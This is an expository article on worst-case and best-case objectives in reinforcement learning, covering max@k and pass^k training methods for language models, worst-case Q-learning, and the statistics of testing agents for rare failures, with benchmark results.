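Each evaluator consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. With λ = 1 and b = 0, the score is the lowest expected return over a set of models, as in a robust MDP. The scale and offset matter once the agent has observed something. The offset stores the value in outcomes that the observation has ruled out, which keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. If the set has a single member, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, which Aryal and colleagues confirm on four simple tasks.

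Their next task has two arms, like those of slot machines, and each gives a reward of 1 or 0. The chance of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and it can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents each assume one extreme combination of the chances, and some of them pick the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with its belief spread evenly over the intervals would also pick the second arm.

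They also test Newcomb's problem, in which the contents of a box depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. The agent finds the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it is given the full payoffs at the start, so the test involves no learning and no rare losses.

The experiment closest to Rare-loss is a "trap bandit". One arm returns 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that returns 1 more often also has a chance of returning −1000. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one and prepares for the worse of the two worlds.

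| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a loss of 1000 | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Regret is the expected reward an agent gives up compared with one that knows the true world. When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly assumes they are safe, and no better than one with the right assumption. Thompson sampling, in which the Bayesian agent acts on a model drawn at random from its beliefs, barely helps when the assumption is wrong, and losses still occur in 64.5 per cent of runs. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent has high regret because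 its caution keeps it on the poorer arm for almost the whole run.

The regret figures imply that the trapped arm loses 1000 once in a hundred pulls and that each run has a hundred pulls. So a Bayesian agent that knew which arm paid more often would avoid the trapped arm as long as it gave the risky world a probability above 4 per cent. The large advantage in the table therefore depends on the Bayesian agent being both wrong and very confident.

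The experiment also provides little evidence about rare losses, because someone who pulled the trapped arm a hundred times would have about a 63 per cent chance of losing 1000 at least once. If the loss had probability q per pull, the trapped arm's expected reward in the risky world would be 0.7 − 1000q, which exceeds the other arm's 0.3 when q is below 0.0004. If q were 0.0003, an infra-Bayesian agent that had identified the arms would pull the trapped one every time and lose 1000 about once in 3,300 pulls.

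An agent that took the minimum over chance would do no better at the start. Until a loss occurs, it cannot be certain from any sequence of ones and zeros which arm has the trap, so both arms keep a worst-case value of −1000 and it has no reason to prefer either. The infra-Bayesian agent can learn from the payments because it averages over that part of its uncertainty.

Aryal and colleagues present their agent as a proof of concept. It handles only tasks with a finite number of outcomes, a small number of hypotheses and no changing state. How to scale it up is an open problem.

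### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An input is whatever the agent receives before it acts, such as a camera image or the prompt typed into a language model. In ordinary use, an unusual input hardly affects the average return because it is rare. An adversary can choose that input on purpose, so the worst case over inputs is the lowest return on any input, however rare.

Rare-loss could take two forms. The first loses 1000 on one particular input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of its usual inputs, and returns 12 on all others. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1000 on every input and otherwise returns 12. In ordinary use, both have the same return distribution, with a mean of 11.90 and a worst-case value of −1000. But the lowest mean return on any input is −1000 for the first version and 11.90 for the second, so an agent that maximizes this minimum ranks the second version above Steady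 and Steady above the first. An adversary could give the first version the bad input every time, but couldn't control when the second version's random losses occur.

The result also depends on which inputs the designer includes in X. If X leaves out the bad input, the version that fails on it scores 12. Adversarial training, in which designers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them, has the same limitation.

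For a language model, the minimum over inputs is more informative than the minimum over chance. Training can't raise the model's lowest possible score, but it can raise the average score on the worst prompt. Rare failures can still occur when that average is high, and an adversary may be able to repeat a prompt. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a terrible answer, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.

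## Best-case objectives and where they are used

Best-case objectives suit a user who can repeat a prompt, needs only one excellent answer, and can discard the rest. Repeated prompting also helps an adversary, who needs only one terrible answer. Researchers now train language models on practical versions of best-case objectives, mostly for mathematics and programming.

### Planning for the best outcome

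The highest achievable best-case value obeys the usual equation for the value of a state, with the best possible next state in place of the average:

Q(s, a) = max [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], over all next states s′ that have positive probability

V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

The agent maximizes over both its own actions and the outcomes of chance, so it plans as if it could choose both. The can-collecting robot would always go searching on a low battery because the battery might last, even if it ran flat 999 times in 1,000. The size of the penalty for a rescue would make no difference.

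An agent can solve these equations by starting from any guess and recalculating repeatedly. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) draws on a theory by Szepesvári and Littman, in which other operations can replace the average as long as they are non-expansions, meaning that the output never changes by more than the largest change in the inputs. The maximum and the minimum are both non-expansions, so with a discount factor of 0.9, each round reduces the largest error by at least a tenth.

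### The best of k attempts

The best-case value can depend on a return so rare that nobody will ever see it. Practical methods therefore use the best of a fixed number of attempts, k. The expected best return is called max@k:

max@k = E[max(G₁, …, G_k)]

Here G₁ to G_k are the returns of k independent attempts. If each attempt is simply right or wrong, with a return of 1 or 0, max@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, which is called pass@k. When a single attempt succeeds with probability w,

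pass@k = 1 − (1 − w)^k

As k grows, max@k tends to the best-case value. To see why, take any number x below the best-case value. By definition, a single attempt exceeds x with some positive probability q. The chance that none of k attempts exceeds x is (1 − q)^k, which shrinks to zero. The best of k attempts therefore almost certainly exceeds x once k is large enough, and x can be as close to the best-case value as we like. (The argument assumes that the mean is finite.)

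For Long-shot, which returns 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the expected best of k attempts is 100(1 − 0.99^k).

| Attempts | Steady, expected best | Rare-loss, expected best | Long-shot, expected best | Chance that Rare-loss loses 1000 at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11.90 | 1.00 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10 | 12.00 | 1.99 | 0.02% |
| 12 | 10 | 12.00 | 11.36 | 0.12% |
| 13 | 10 | 12.00 | 12.25 | 0.13% |
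| 100 | 10 | 12.00 | 63.40 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12.00 | 99.996 | 9.5% |

Under max@k, the expected best return from k attempts, Long-shot overtakes Rare-loss at 13 attempts. Unlike the best-case value, max@k depends on how likely the win is. If Long-shot won once in a billion attempts, its expected best return from 1,000 attempts would be only 0.0001.

The table also shows that max@k hides almost every loss even at k = 2. The best of two attempts from Rare-loss is −1000 only if both lose, which happens once in 100 million pairs. The chance that at least one of them loses is almost double the chance for a single attempt.

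Some searches need only one good result. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a method that keeps training a model while it works on a single problem, such as writing a faster kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code). The method builds new attempts on earlier ones and rates each starting point by the highest reward earned from it, not the average. It adds a bonus for starting points it has rarely tried. *CURIO* (2026), a later method of the same kind, adds a reward for surprising steps. According to its description, a strong emphasis on high rewards may reduce exploration of directions that look poor now but are promising.

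### Giving credit to the right answers

To train a language model on such tasks, engineers usually sample several answers to each question, weight each one, and adjust the model to make answers with larger weights more likely. In ordinary training, which maximises the mean reward, the weight is the answer's reward, usually minus a baseline such as the average reward of the answers sampled for that question.

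*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on mean reward often doesn't match how people use or test the model. It compares two policies. The first has a mean reward of 6 and an expected best-of-two reward of 6, and the second has a mean of 5 and an expected best-of-two of 7.5. (For example, the first could always score 6, and the second could score 0 or 10 with equal probability.) Training on the mean selects the first policy, even if the user will take the better of two answers.

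The obvious remedy is to sample k answers and give all of them the highest reward in the group. But then a bad answer gets credit whenever it appears alongside a good one, a problem that Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking". They avoid it by working out how much each answer contributes. For right-or-wrong tasks, the derivative of pass@k with respect to w is

k(1 − w)^(k−1)

Each correct answer gets this weight, and wrong answers get zero. With k = 10, the weight is about 9.1 for a question that the model answers correctly 1 per cent of the time and about 0.02 for one that it gets right half the time. The model already has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of solving the second question within ten attempts, so answering it more reliably would hardly raise pass@10.

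The true w is unknown, so the method has to estimate the weight from n sampled answers, of which c are correct. Inserting c/n into the formula gives a biased estimate. For each correct answer, Zhang and colleagues instead look at every group of k − 1 answers among the other n − 1, and calculate the fraction that contain no correct answer:

C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying this fraction by k gives an unbiased estimate of the weight. With 16 answers and k = 4, the weight is 3.2 if two are correct and about 0.5 if eight are. It is zero if 14 or more are correct, because there are too few wrong answers to form a group of three.

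Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with k set to 2, 4 or 8, and tested it on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. RSPO beat the version with hitchhiking on all five benchmarks, and the hitchhiking version got worse as k increased. Models tended to do best when trained and tested with the same k. On AIME 2024, for instance, ordinary training was best for a single attempt, while training with k = 8 was best for eight attempts. The pattern also held for a 7-billion-parameter model and on two newer benchmarks that could not have been in the models' original training data. Zhang and colleagues present these results as curves without tables, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

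These results are relevant to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to reason. Other researchers had found that, given many attempts at each problem, a model often solves more problems before this training than after it. Zhang and colleagues reply that the training in those studies maximised success on one attempt, so a poor result on many attempts is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could achieve.

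### Less noisy training

Even an unbiased estimate can be too noisy to train on efficiently. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) studies this problem in an earlier method called PKPO. PKPO weights each answer by the average amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others, counting zero when it doesn't beat them. These weights are never negative, so training never directly makes a bad answer less likely, and their positive average adds noise.

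MaxPO weights each answer by the average best score of the groups of k that include it, minus the average best score of the groups that exclude it. Suppose one of four answers is correct and k is 2. Pairs that include the correct answer have a best score of 1 and the rest have a best score of 0, so its weight is 1. For a wrong answer, the two averages are 1/3 and 2/3, so its weight is −1/3. The weights add up to zero, as they do for any set of answers. PKPO would give the correct answer a weight of 1 and the others zero.

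Takashiro and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with k = 2 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Compared with PKPO, MaxPO raised average pass@256 by 5.2 per cent on the Qwen model and 2.4 per cent on the Llama model. On the Llama model, an approximate measure of noise in the training updates was 77.4 per cent lower by the end of training. With very few attempts, MaxPO had no clear advantage over GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard method that trains on the mean.

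### Every score level at once

Both RSPO and MaxPO require the designer to choose k. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective, TailRL, that doesn't. For a reward R between 0 and 1, the mean is the chance of exceeding a level τ, added up over all levels. TailRL adds up the logarithms of those chances instead:

mean = ∫₀¹ P(R > τ) dτ

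TailRL = ∫₀¹ log P(R > τ) dτ

TailRL uses the logarithm of the chance of exceeding each level of return, so doubling any of these chances increases the objective by the same amount. Raising the chance for one level from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts as much as raising the chance for another level from 40 to 80 per cent. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that TailRL's training update equals the update for the mean return of one attempt, plus half the update for the best of two attempts, plus a third of the update for the best of three, and so on.

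In practice, the method shares the credit for each reward level equally among the sampled answers that exceed it. If three answers score 0.2 and one scores 1, all four share the credit up to 0.2, so each gets 0.05. The best answer also gets all the credit above 0.2, for a total of 0.85. Its weight is 17 times that of each of the others, compared with 5 times when weights are proportional to rewards.

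One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was the rewrite's speed-up if it passed all the tests, and zero otherwise. Before training, 74.4 per cent of rewrites were wrong, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and only 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. Under GRPO and a similar method called RLOO, the model learned to copy the original program, which is nearly always correct and earns a reward of 1. After training, the best of 1,024 attempts had an average speed-up of 0.98 with GRPO and 0.96 with RLOO, compared with 7.7 with TailRL. TailRL's individual rewrites failed the tests more often, but their mean reward was 2.92.

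That mean is almost three times what GRPO and RLOO achieved, although both are designed to maximise the mean. So TailRL's advantage on this task came partly from the other methods getting stuck on a policy with a poor mean return, and not only from its different objective.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, isolate this effect in a task with 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action earns 1, but the agent starts out strongly favouring one that earns 0.6. When trained on the mean, it stays with that action. When trained on an entropic criterion that favours high rewards, it finds the best action if the emphasis on high rewards is strong enough, though too strong an emphasis slows learning. Because the rewards are fixed, always taking the best action maximises the mean, the best-case value and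 the worst-case value. A best-case objective can therefore help an agent search for better actions even when only the average matters.

### Gains from a risk-averse objective

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) improved mathematical reasoning with an objective that emphasises low scores instead of high ones. The method groups a model's answers to five questions into a bundle, whose score is the number of correct answers. Training gives extra weight to the lowest fifth of bundle scores and ignores the highest fifth. On six difficult mathematics benchmarks, its 1.5-billion-parameter model answered an average of 46.65 per cent of questions correctly on one attempt, compared with 43.87 per cent for DAPO, the best competing method, and 40.41 per cent for GRPO.

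A risk-seeking version, which emphasised the highest bundle scores, was ahead for the first 50 training steps but then rose only from 52 to 54 per cent on the MATH benchmark, while the risk-averse version rose from 52 to 56. The risk-seeking version's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers, fell sharply. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' risk-seeking method kept entropy higher as k increased.

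The two results are compatible because the objectives apply to different distributions. RSPO's objective applies to many attempts at the same question and rewards a rare success, so hard questions get most of the weight. With k = 8, a correct answer has a weight of about 3.8 if the model solves the question 10 per cent of the time, and less than a millionth if it solves it 90 per cent of the time. RiskPO's objective applies to scores across different questions and gives more weight to low scores, which come mostly from hard questions. Both methods therefore direct training towards hard questions. The risk-seeking version of RiskPO directs it towards bundles of easy ones, so its failure is not evidence against max@k.

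RiskPO's success is also not evidence for the literal worst-case objective. A bundle always has some chance of scoring zero, so its worst-case value stays at zero throughout training. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO's advantage over GRPO also depended on bundling. RiskPO averaged 68.25 per cent with bundles of five and 65.80 per cent without bundling, compared with 66.55 per cent for GRPO. Ren and colleagues compare RiskPO only with methods that train on the mean, so it is unclear whether it would beat RSPO or MaxPO.

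### When a best-case objective does no harm

A best-case objective is harmless if attempts use few resources and are reversible, a reliable checker picks the best one, and the user discards the rest. For example, if someone asks for 100 proofs of a theorem and keeps one that a proof-checking program accepts, the other 99 do no harm. Because the user receives only the best result, max@k is the average return of the whole procedure, so even someone who always prefers the highest mean should want to maximise it.

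If each attempt deducts 1 point, a single attempt with Long-shot has a mean of zero. A second attempt adds only 0.99 to the expected best return, less than the point it deducts, and every later attempt adds even less. Repetition can therefore no longer make Long-shot worthwhile, whereas one attempt with Rare-loss still has a mean of 10.90.

Without a checker, a user who picks one of Long-shot's results at random gets 1 on average, however many there are. An imperfect checker can also remove much of the benefit. If it accepts every success and 1 in 100 failures, about half the results it accepts are failures, so the user's average approaches about 50, not 100, as the number of attempts grows.

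Training on a best-case objective with an imperfect checker can teach the model to produce the checker's mistakes. If the checker gives a worthless answer a score of 1000 once in a million attempts, the mean score rises by only 0.001, but the best-case value rises to at least 1000. A best-case objective thus exaggerates rare overestimates, just as a worst-case objective exaggerates rare losses. Ordinary measurement noise also inflates the best score, since the largest of 1,024 normally distributed errors is typically more than three standard deviations above zero. Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured program speed in a simulator to keep timing noise from creating false improvements.

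The evidence for these methods comes mostly from tasks where answers can be checked reliably. Zhang and colleagues chose mathematics partly because learned reward models may not match what people want. Jiang and colleagues describe pass@k as an approximation to choosing the best answer "under a reliable reward model". Takashiro and colleagues leave noisy rewards for future work.

### Agents whose every attempt counts

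The objective is most dangerous when attempts have real consequences and nobody can discard the failures. For example, if an agent trades with real money and Long-shot loses 50 instead of 0 whenever it fails to win, Long-shot's mean return falls to −48.5. Its expected best of k attempts is 100 − 150 × 0.99^k, which still overtakes Rare-loss at k = 54, so training on max@54 would select Long-shot. Over 54 real trades, Long-shot would lose about 2,600 points on average, while Rare-loss would gain about 640.

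When every trade counts, the total return matters, so the designer should at least use the mean. If a single bad trade could bankrupt the owner, the lowest return matters more. For Rare-loss, the expected best return in 1,000 attempts is 12, but the expected worst is about −84.

For right-or-wrong tasks, the corresponding worst-case measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10), but only a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten. Training on pass@10 therefore gives almost no reward for making the agent more reliable. It also gives every wrong answer zero weight, whether the failure is a harmless typing error or the deletion of a customer's files.

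A benchmark can hide this problem by making every attempt harmless. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained two versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to click on the right part of a computer screen, and tested them on a benchmark called ScreenSpot-Pro. With TailRL, the smaller model needed only 8 attempts to match the success rate that RLOO reached with 1,024, and the larger model needed only 4. But the clicks were coordinates on a still image, so a wrong one had no effect. On a real computer, the first wrong click might send an email or delete a folder. For a single click, TailRL and RLOO had similar success rates, so an agent that has to get it right the first time would gain little from choosing TailRL over RLOO. (TailRL did beat GRPO on a single click.)

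The programming experiment showed a more direct drawback, which is that TailRL's individual rewrites failed more often than those of the models that had learned to copy. The higher failure rate is worth accepting when tests catch the broken programs, but an agent that deployed every rewrite without testing it would break more software. The reward also didn't distinguish a program that gave a wrong answer from one that did serious damage.

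A designer can restore some of the safety by letting the agent practise in a simulation and carrying out only its best attempt. This works if the attempt produces something that keeps its value, such as a proof or a tested program, but not if the attempt was merely lucky. If Long-shot wins 100 in a simulation, repeating it in the real world still has only a 1 per cent chance of winning.

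## Learning and testing a worst-case value from samples

A designer who trains on the best of k attempts can use a modest batch of samples, because a win too rare to appear in them hardly affects the score. But a loss that occurs once in a million episodes can determine the worst-case value, and a run of a thousand episodes will almost certainly not include it. This is a problem both for an agent that learns by trial and error and for engineers who test a finished agent.

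### The worst-case Bellman equation

Researchers use the name "Bellman equation", after Richard Bellman, for any equation that links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. In the worst-case version, a minimum over the possible next states replaces the usual average:

Q(s, a) = min [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], over all next states s′ that have positive probability

V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

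The agent chooses the best action assuming that the worst possible next state will follow. The can-collecting robot would therefore never search on a low battery, because the battery might run flat and incur the penalty of −3, which the robot can avoid by going home to recharge.

Engineers who know which transitions are possible can solve the equation without sampling, but an agent that doesn't know them has to discover them by acting.

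### Q-hat learning

Q-learning is the standard way to learn such values by acting. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step, it calculates a target by adding the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for the best-looking action in the next state. It then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards the target. Over many visits, high and low targets roughly cancel out, so the estimate settles near the mean.

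Heger proposed Q-hat learning as the worst-case counterpart. His version minimises the worst-case cost. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning*, writes the update for rewards:

Q(s, a) ← min { Q(s, a), r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) }

The agent keeps the lowest target it has seen. It needs no learning rate, the fraction that controls how far ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate.

Because the estimates can only fall, they have to start high. If every estimate started at −60 and no return were ever that low, the estimates would never change, and the agent would never learn to prefer one action to another. A safe starting value is one that no policy can exceed. For example, if no reward is above some positive number R, R/(1 − γ) is high enough.

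### Road and Bridge

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between two routes, Road and Bridge. Road always returns 6. Bridge returns −50 on average once in 100 crossings and 9 otherwise. The agent's estimates for both routes start at 20, and it always takes the route with the higher estimate. The table shows a run in which the first −50 comes on the hundredth crossing.

| Episode | Route taken | Return | Estimate for Road | Estimate for Bridge |
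|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | Road | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| 2 to 100 | Bridge | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 101 | Bridge | −50 | 6 | −50 |
| 102 onwards | Road | 6 | 6 | −50 |

The agent crosses until its first −50 and then always takes Road, which is the right policy under the worst-case objective. The first −50 takes 100 crossings on average. Half of learners get a −50 within 69 crossings, but about one in twenty makes 298 crossings without getting one.

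Bridge has a mean return of 8.41, so the agent earns more per episode while it is learning than it ever does afterwards. This drop results from the worst-case objective, not from a fault in the learning rule.

A more serious problem is that the agent finds out about the disaster only by having one. If −50 stands for a repair bill, the agent can pay once and avoid the bridge from then on. If it stands for a fall that destroys the robot, the knowledge comes too late. Training in a simulator avoids the damage, but only if the simulator includes the rare failure. (Engineers can also search for failures on purpose instead of waiting for them to happen.)

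The delay is also longer when the loss is rarer. If the agent had to choose between Steady and Rare-loss, it would follow Rare-loss for about 10,000 episodes before its first loss of 1000. If the loss came once in a billion episodes, the agent would probably never switch to Steady. The probability of the loss therefore affects how an agent behaves when it has to learn the worst-case value, even though it doesn't affect the true value.

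Q-hat learning is also very sensitive to errors in the data. Suppose a faulty sensor records a return of −100 for one trip by Road. The estimate for Road drops to −100, which is below the −50 for Bridge, so the agent crosses the bridge from then on and loses 50 once in every 100 trips. Normal trips by Road would never correct the estimate. With the same faulty reading, an ordinary Q-learner that moves each estimate a tenth of the way to its target would lower its estimate for Road from 6 to −4.6, and 23 normal trips would bring it back above 5.

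In a longer task, the false value also spreads back to every earlier state where no action is certain to avoid it. Real losses can also become out of date. Even if engineers repair the bridge so that it never fails again, its estimate stays at −50.

Tosatto calls Q-hat learning "too pessimistic" and describes a milder rule, β-pessimistic Q-learning, which Gaskett proposed in 2003. Its target is a weighted average of the estimates for the best next action (weight 1 − β) and the worst (weight β). Tosatto notes that this does not truly optimise the worst case but works better in practice. The rule still averages over chance and is pessimistic only about the agent's own next action. With Road and Bridge there is no next action, so β has no effect. The estimate for Bridge would settle near 8.41, and the agent would keep crossing.

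### Worst Path RL

Du and colleagues give an algorithm, MaxWP, with a proven guarantee for Worst Path RL, the problem of maximising the lowest possible return. MaxWP only has to learn which states can follow each action, not how likely they are.

MaxWP keeps a record of every next state the agent has seen after each action. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step with the worst-case Bellman equation, taking the minimum over the next states in the record. The agent follows the resulting policy for one episode and adds any new transitions to the record. (An action that the agent has never tried has no recorded next states, so it needs a high provisional value, as in Q-hat learning.)

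If the record lacks a possible next state, the minimum can be too high but never too low. Such overestimates tend to correct themselves, because an agent that chooses an action for its inflated value keeps taking it until the missing state occurs. If the inflated value still isn't high enough for the agent to choose the action, the error does no harm.

MaxWP is also easier to correct than Q-hat learning. An engineer who finds a false transition in MaxWP's record can delete it and recalculate, but Q-hat learning keeps only the final minimum, without the data needed to recalculate it.

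Du and colleagues measure performance by regret, summed over episodes. An episode's regret is the highest achievable worst-case value minus the worst-case value of the agent's policy. In Road and Bridge, each episode in which the agent chooses Bridge adds 6 − (−50) = 56, whether or not that crossing goes wrong. With about 100 crossings before the first −50, the expected total is about 5,600, and later episodes add nothing.

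Total regret therefore has a limit that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Du and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most a constant times

Σ over (s, a) of H ln(SA/δ) / [ u(s, a) · p_min(s, a) ]

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The factor p_min(s, a) is the probability of the least likely next state that can follow action a in state s. The factor u(s, a) is the smallest nonzero probability, over all policies, that the agent takes action a in state s at least once in an episode.

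For ordinary reinforcement learning, the corresponding bound in the same paper grows with the square root of the number of episodes. An agent that only needs to know which transitions are possible can finish learning them, but one that compares means has to keep refining its estimates of the probabilities, and it can make mistakes for a long time when the means are nearly tied.

The limit can still be very large, because both probabilities are in the denominator. If the bridge failed once in a million crossings, expected regret would be 56 million instead of 5,600. If a dangerous state comes up in 1 in 100 episodes, and the rarest transition from it happens 1 time in 10,000, the agent needs about a million episodes to see that transition once. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same two factors, so no algorithm can avoid them in general.

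### When the learner can stop

MaxWP can run indefinitely. Engineers who want a finished policy need a stopping rule that ends learning once the chosen policy is close to the best with high probability. Du and colleagues leave finding such a rule for Worst Path RL as an open problem. They point out that confidence intervals can't be established for the minimum, so it is hard to tell when the estimates are accurate enough.

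No stopping rule can choose correctly between Road and Bridge at least 95 per cent of the time for every possible probability of failure. Suppose one could. If the bridge never fails, the rule must eventually stop and recommend Bridge. Say it nearly always does so within n crossings. If the bridge instead fails with a probability far smaller than 1/n, those n crossings will almost certainly include no failures, so the rule will again recommend Bridge, which is now the wrong choice.

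The argument doesn't hold if the engineers know a minimum probability for every possible transition, though they can't learn that minimum from the crossings themselves. If they know that a bridge that can fail has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each crossing, about 30,000 safe crossings are enough for 95 per cent confidence that this bridge can't fail.

There appears to be no published stopping rule for Worst Path RL itself. The closest later result seems to be for the entropic criterion, which scores a policy through an exponential of its return and approaches the worst-case value as its aversion to risk increases. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, give a stopping rule for this criterion. The number of episodes it needs grows roughly in proportion to

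e^(|β| G_max)

Here |β| measures the strength of risk aversion, and G_max is the highest return that any policy can produce. If G_max is 10, this factor is about 22,000 when |β| is 1 and about 485 million when |β| is 2. Essakine and Vernade prove a matching lower bound, so the exponential growth is unavoidable. Their hard cases for a risk-averse agent contain a failure whose probability shrinks exponentially as |β| grows, so the agent needs more episodes to detect it. The worst-case value corresponds to an infinite |β|, for which the bound is also infinite.

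Du and colleagues give a stopping algorithm for Iterated CVaR, which averages over the worst fraction α of next states at each step. But the algorithm's bound also becomes infinite as α approaches zero.

### How many episodes a test needs

The arithmetic is simpler if the policy is already fixed and engineers only want to know whether it can produce a terrible return. Suppose each episode produces the loss with probability p, independently of the others. One episode avoids it with probability 1 − p, and N episodes all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore

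P(at least one loss in N episodes) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the loss, (1 − p)^N has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Probability of the loss | Test episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of at least one loss in 10,000 deployed episodes | Chance of at least one loss in a million deployed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
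| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 0.001% | 0.1% |

People often use an agent far more than they test it. Suppose engineers test Rare-loss for 1,000 episodes and then deploy it for 10,000. There is a 90 per cent chance that every test episode returns 12, and a 57 per cent chance that this happens and the deployed agent then loses 1000 at least once.

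Engineers can also use this formula to put an upper limit on p from test results. After N episodes without a loss, they can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/N. For 10,000 deployed episodes to carry at most a 1 per cent chance of a loss, p must be at most about one in a million. Confirming that with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million test episodes without a loss. At these levels of risk and confidence, engineers need about 300 test episodes for every deployed one. They cannot show that p is exactly zero, however many episodes they run without a loss.

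The lowest return in a test is therefore an optimistic estimate of the worst-case value. It can equal the true value or exceed it, and more testing can lower it but not raise it.

These calculations assume that test episodes are independent and resemble those in deployment. Many runs of the same few tasks don't meet this assumption. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulates 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The standard error of the average success rate is 0.025 if the 400 attempts are treated as independent evidence about tasks in general, but almost three times as large, 0.073, after accounting for there being only 20 tasks. More attempts at the same tasks also can't reveal a failure that occurs only on other tasks.

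### Measuring repeated success with pass^k

If a single attempt succeeds with probability w, the chance that all of k independent attempts succeed is

pass^k = w^k

The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use software tools while they talk to customers. Testers calculate it for each task and then average over the tasks, and this order affects the result. An agent that always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest has a pass^20 of 50 per cent. If it instead succeeded half the time on every task, its average success rate would be the same, but its pass^20 would be about one in a million.

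Testers don't know w, so they have to estimate pass^k from n runs, of which c succeed. There are two common estimators:

plug-in estimate = (c/n)^k

unbiased estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The unbiased estimate is the fraction of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, only one of the 45 possible groups consists entirely of successes, so the unbiased estimate is 2.2 per cent. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8 per cent.

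The plug-in estimate is too high on average because it in effect counts the same successful run more than once. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25 per cent, and testers run it twice. The plug-in estimate is 0 if both runs fail (probability one quarter), 25 per cent if one succeeds (one half) and 100 per cent if both do (one quarter), so it averages 37.5 per cent. The unbiased estimate is 100 per cent if both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages 25 per cent.

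The unbiased estimate also has a drawback, because it is zero whenever there are fewer than k successes. When k equals the number of runs, 19 successes in 20 runs give the same estimate as none. Testers comparing weak agents on hard tasks may therefore prefer the plug-in estimate. They should say which estimate they used, since the two can differ by more than rival models do.

### The Thinkingbox results

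*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger tests of this kind. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, which first appeared in August 2026, has 507 tasks from online retail, hotels, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In a typical task, a customer asks for a refund, and the agent has to look up the order, check the company's policy, ask for missing details and update the right records. Another language model plays the customer.

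After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the one the task requires. The attempt fails if a change is missing, a value is wrong or there is an extra change. For 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each task, restoring the original database every time.

The table shows results for five of the 18 models. The last column is the share of tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded, which is the unbiased estimate of pass^20.

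| Model | Average success rate (pass@1) | At least one success in 20 (pass@20) | All 20 runs successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

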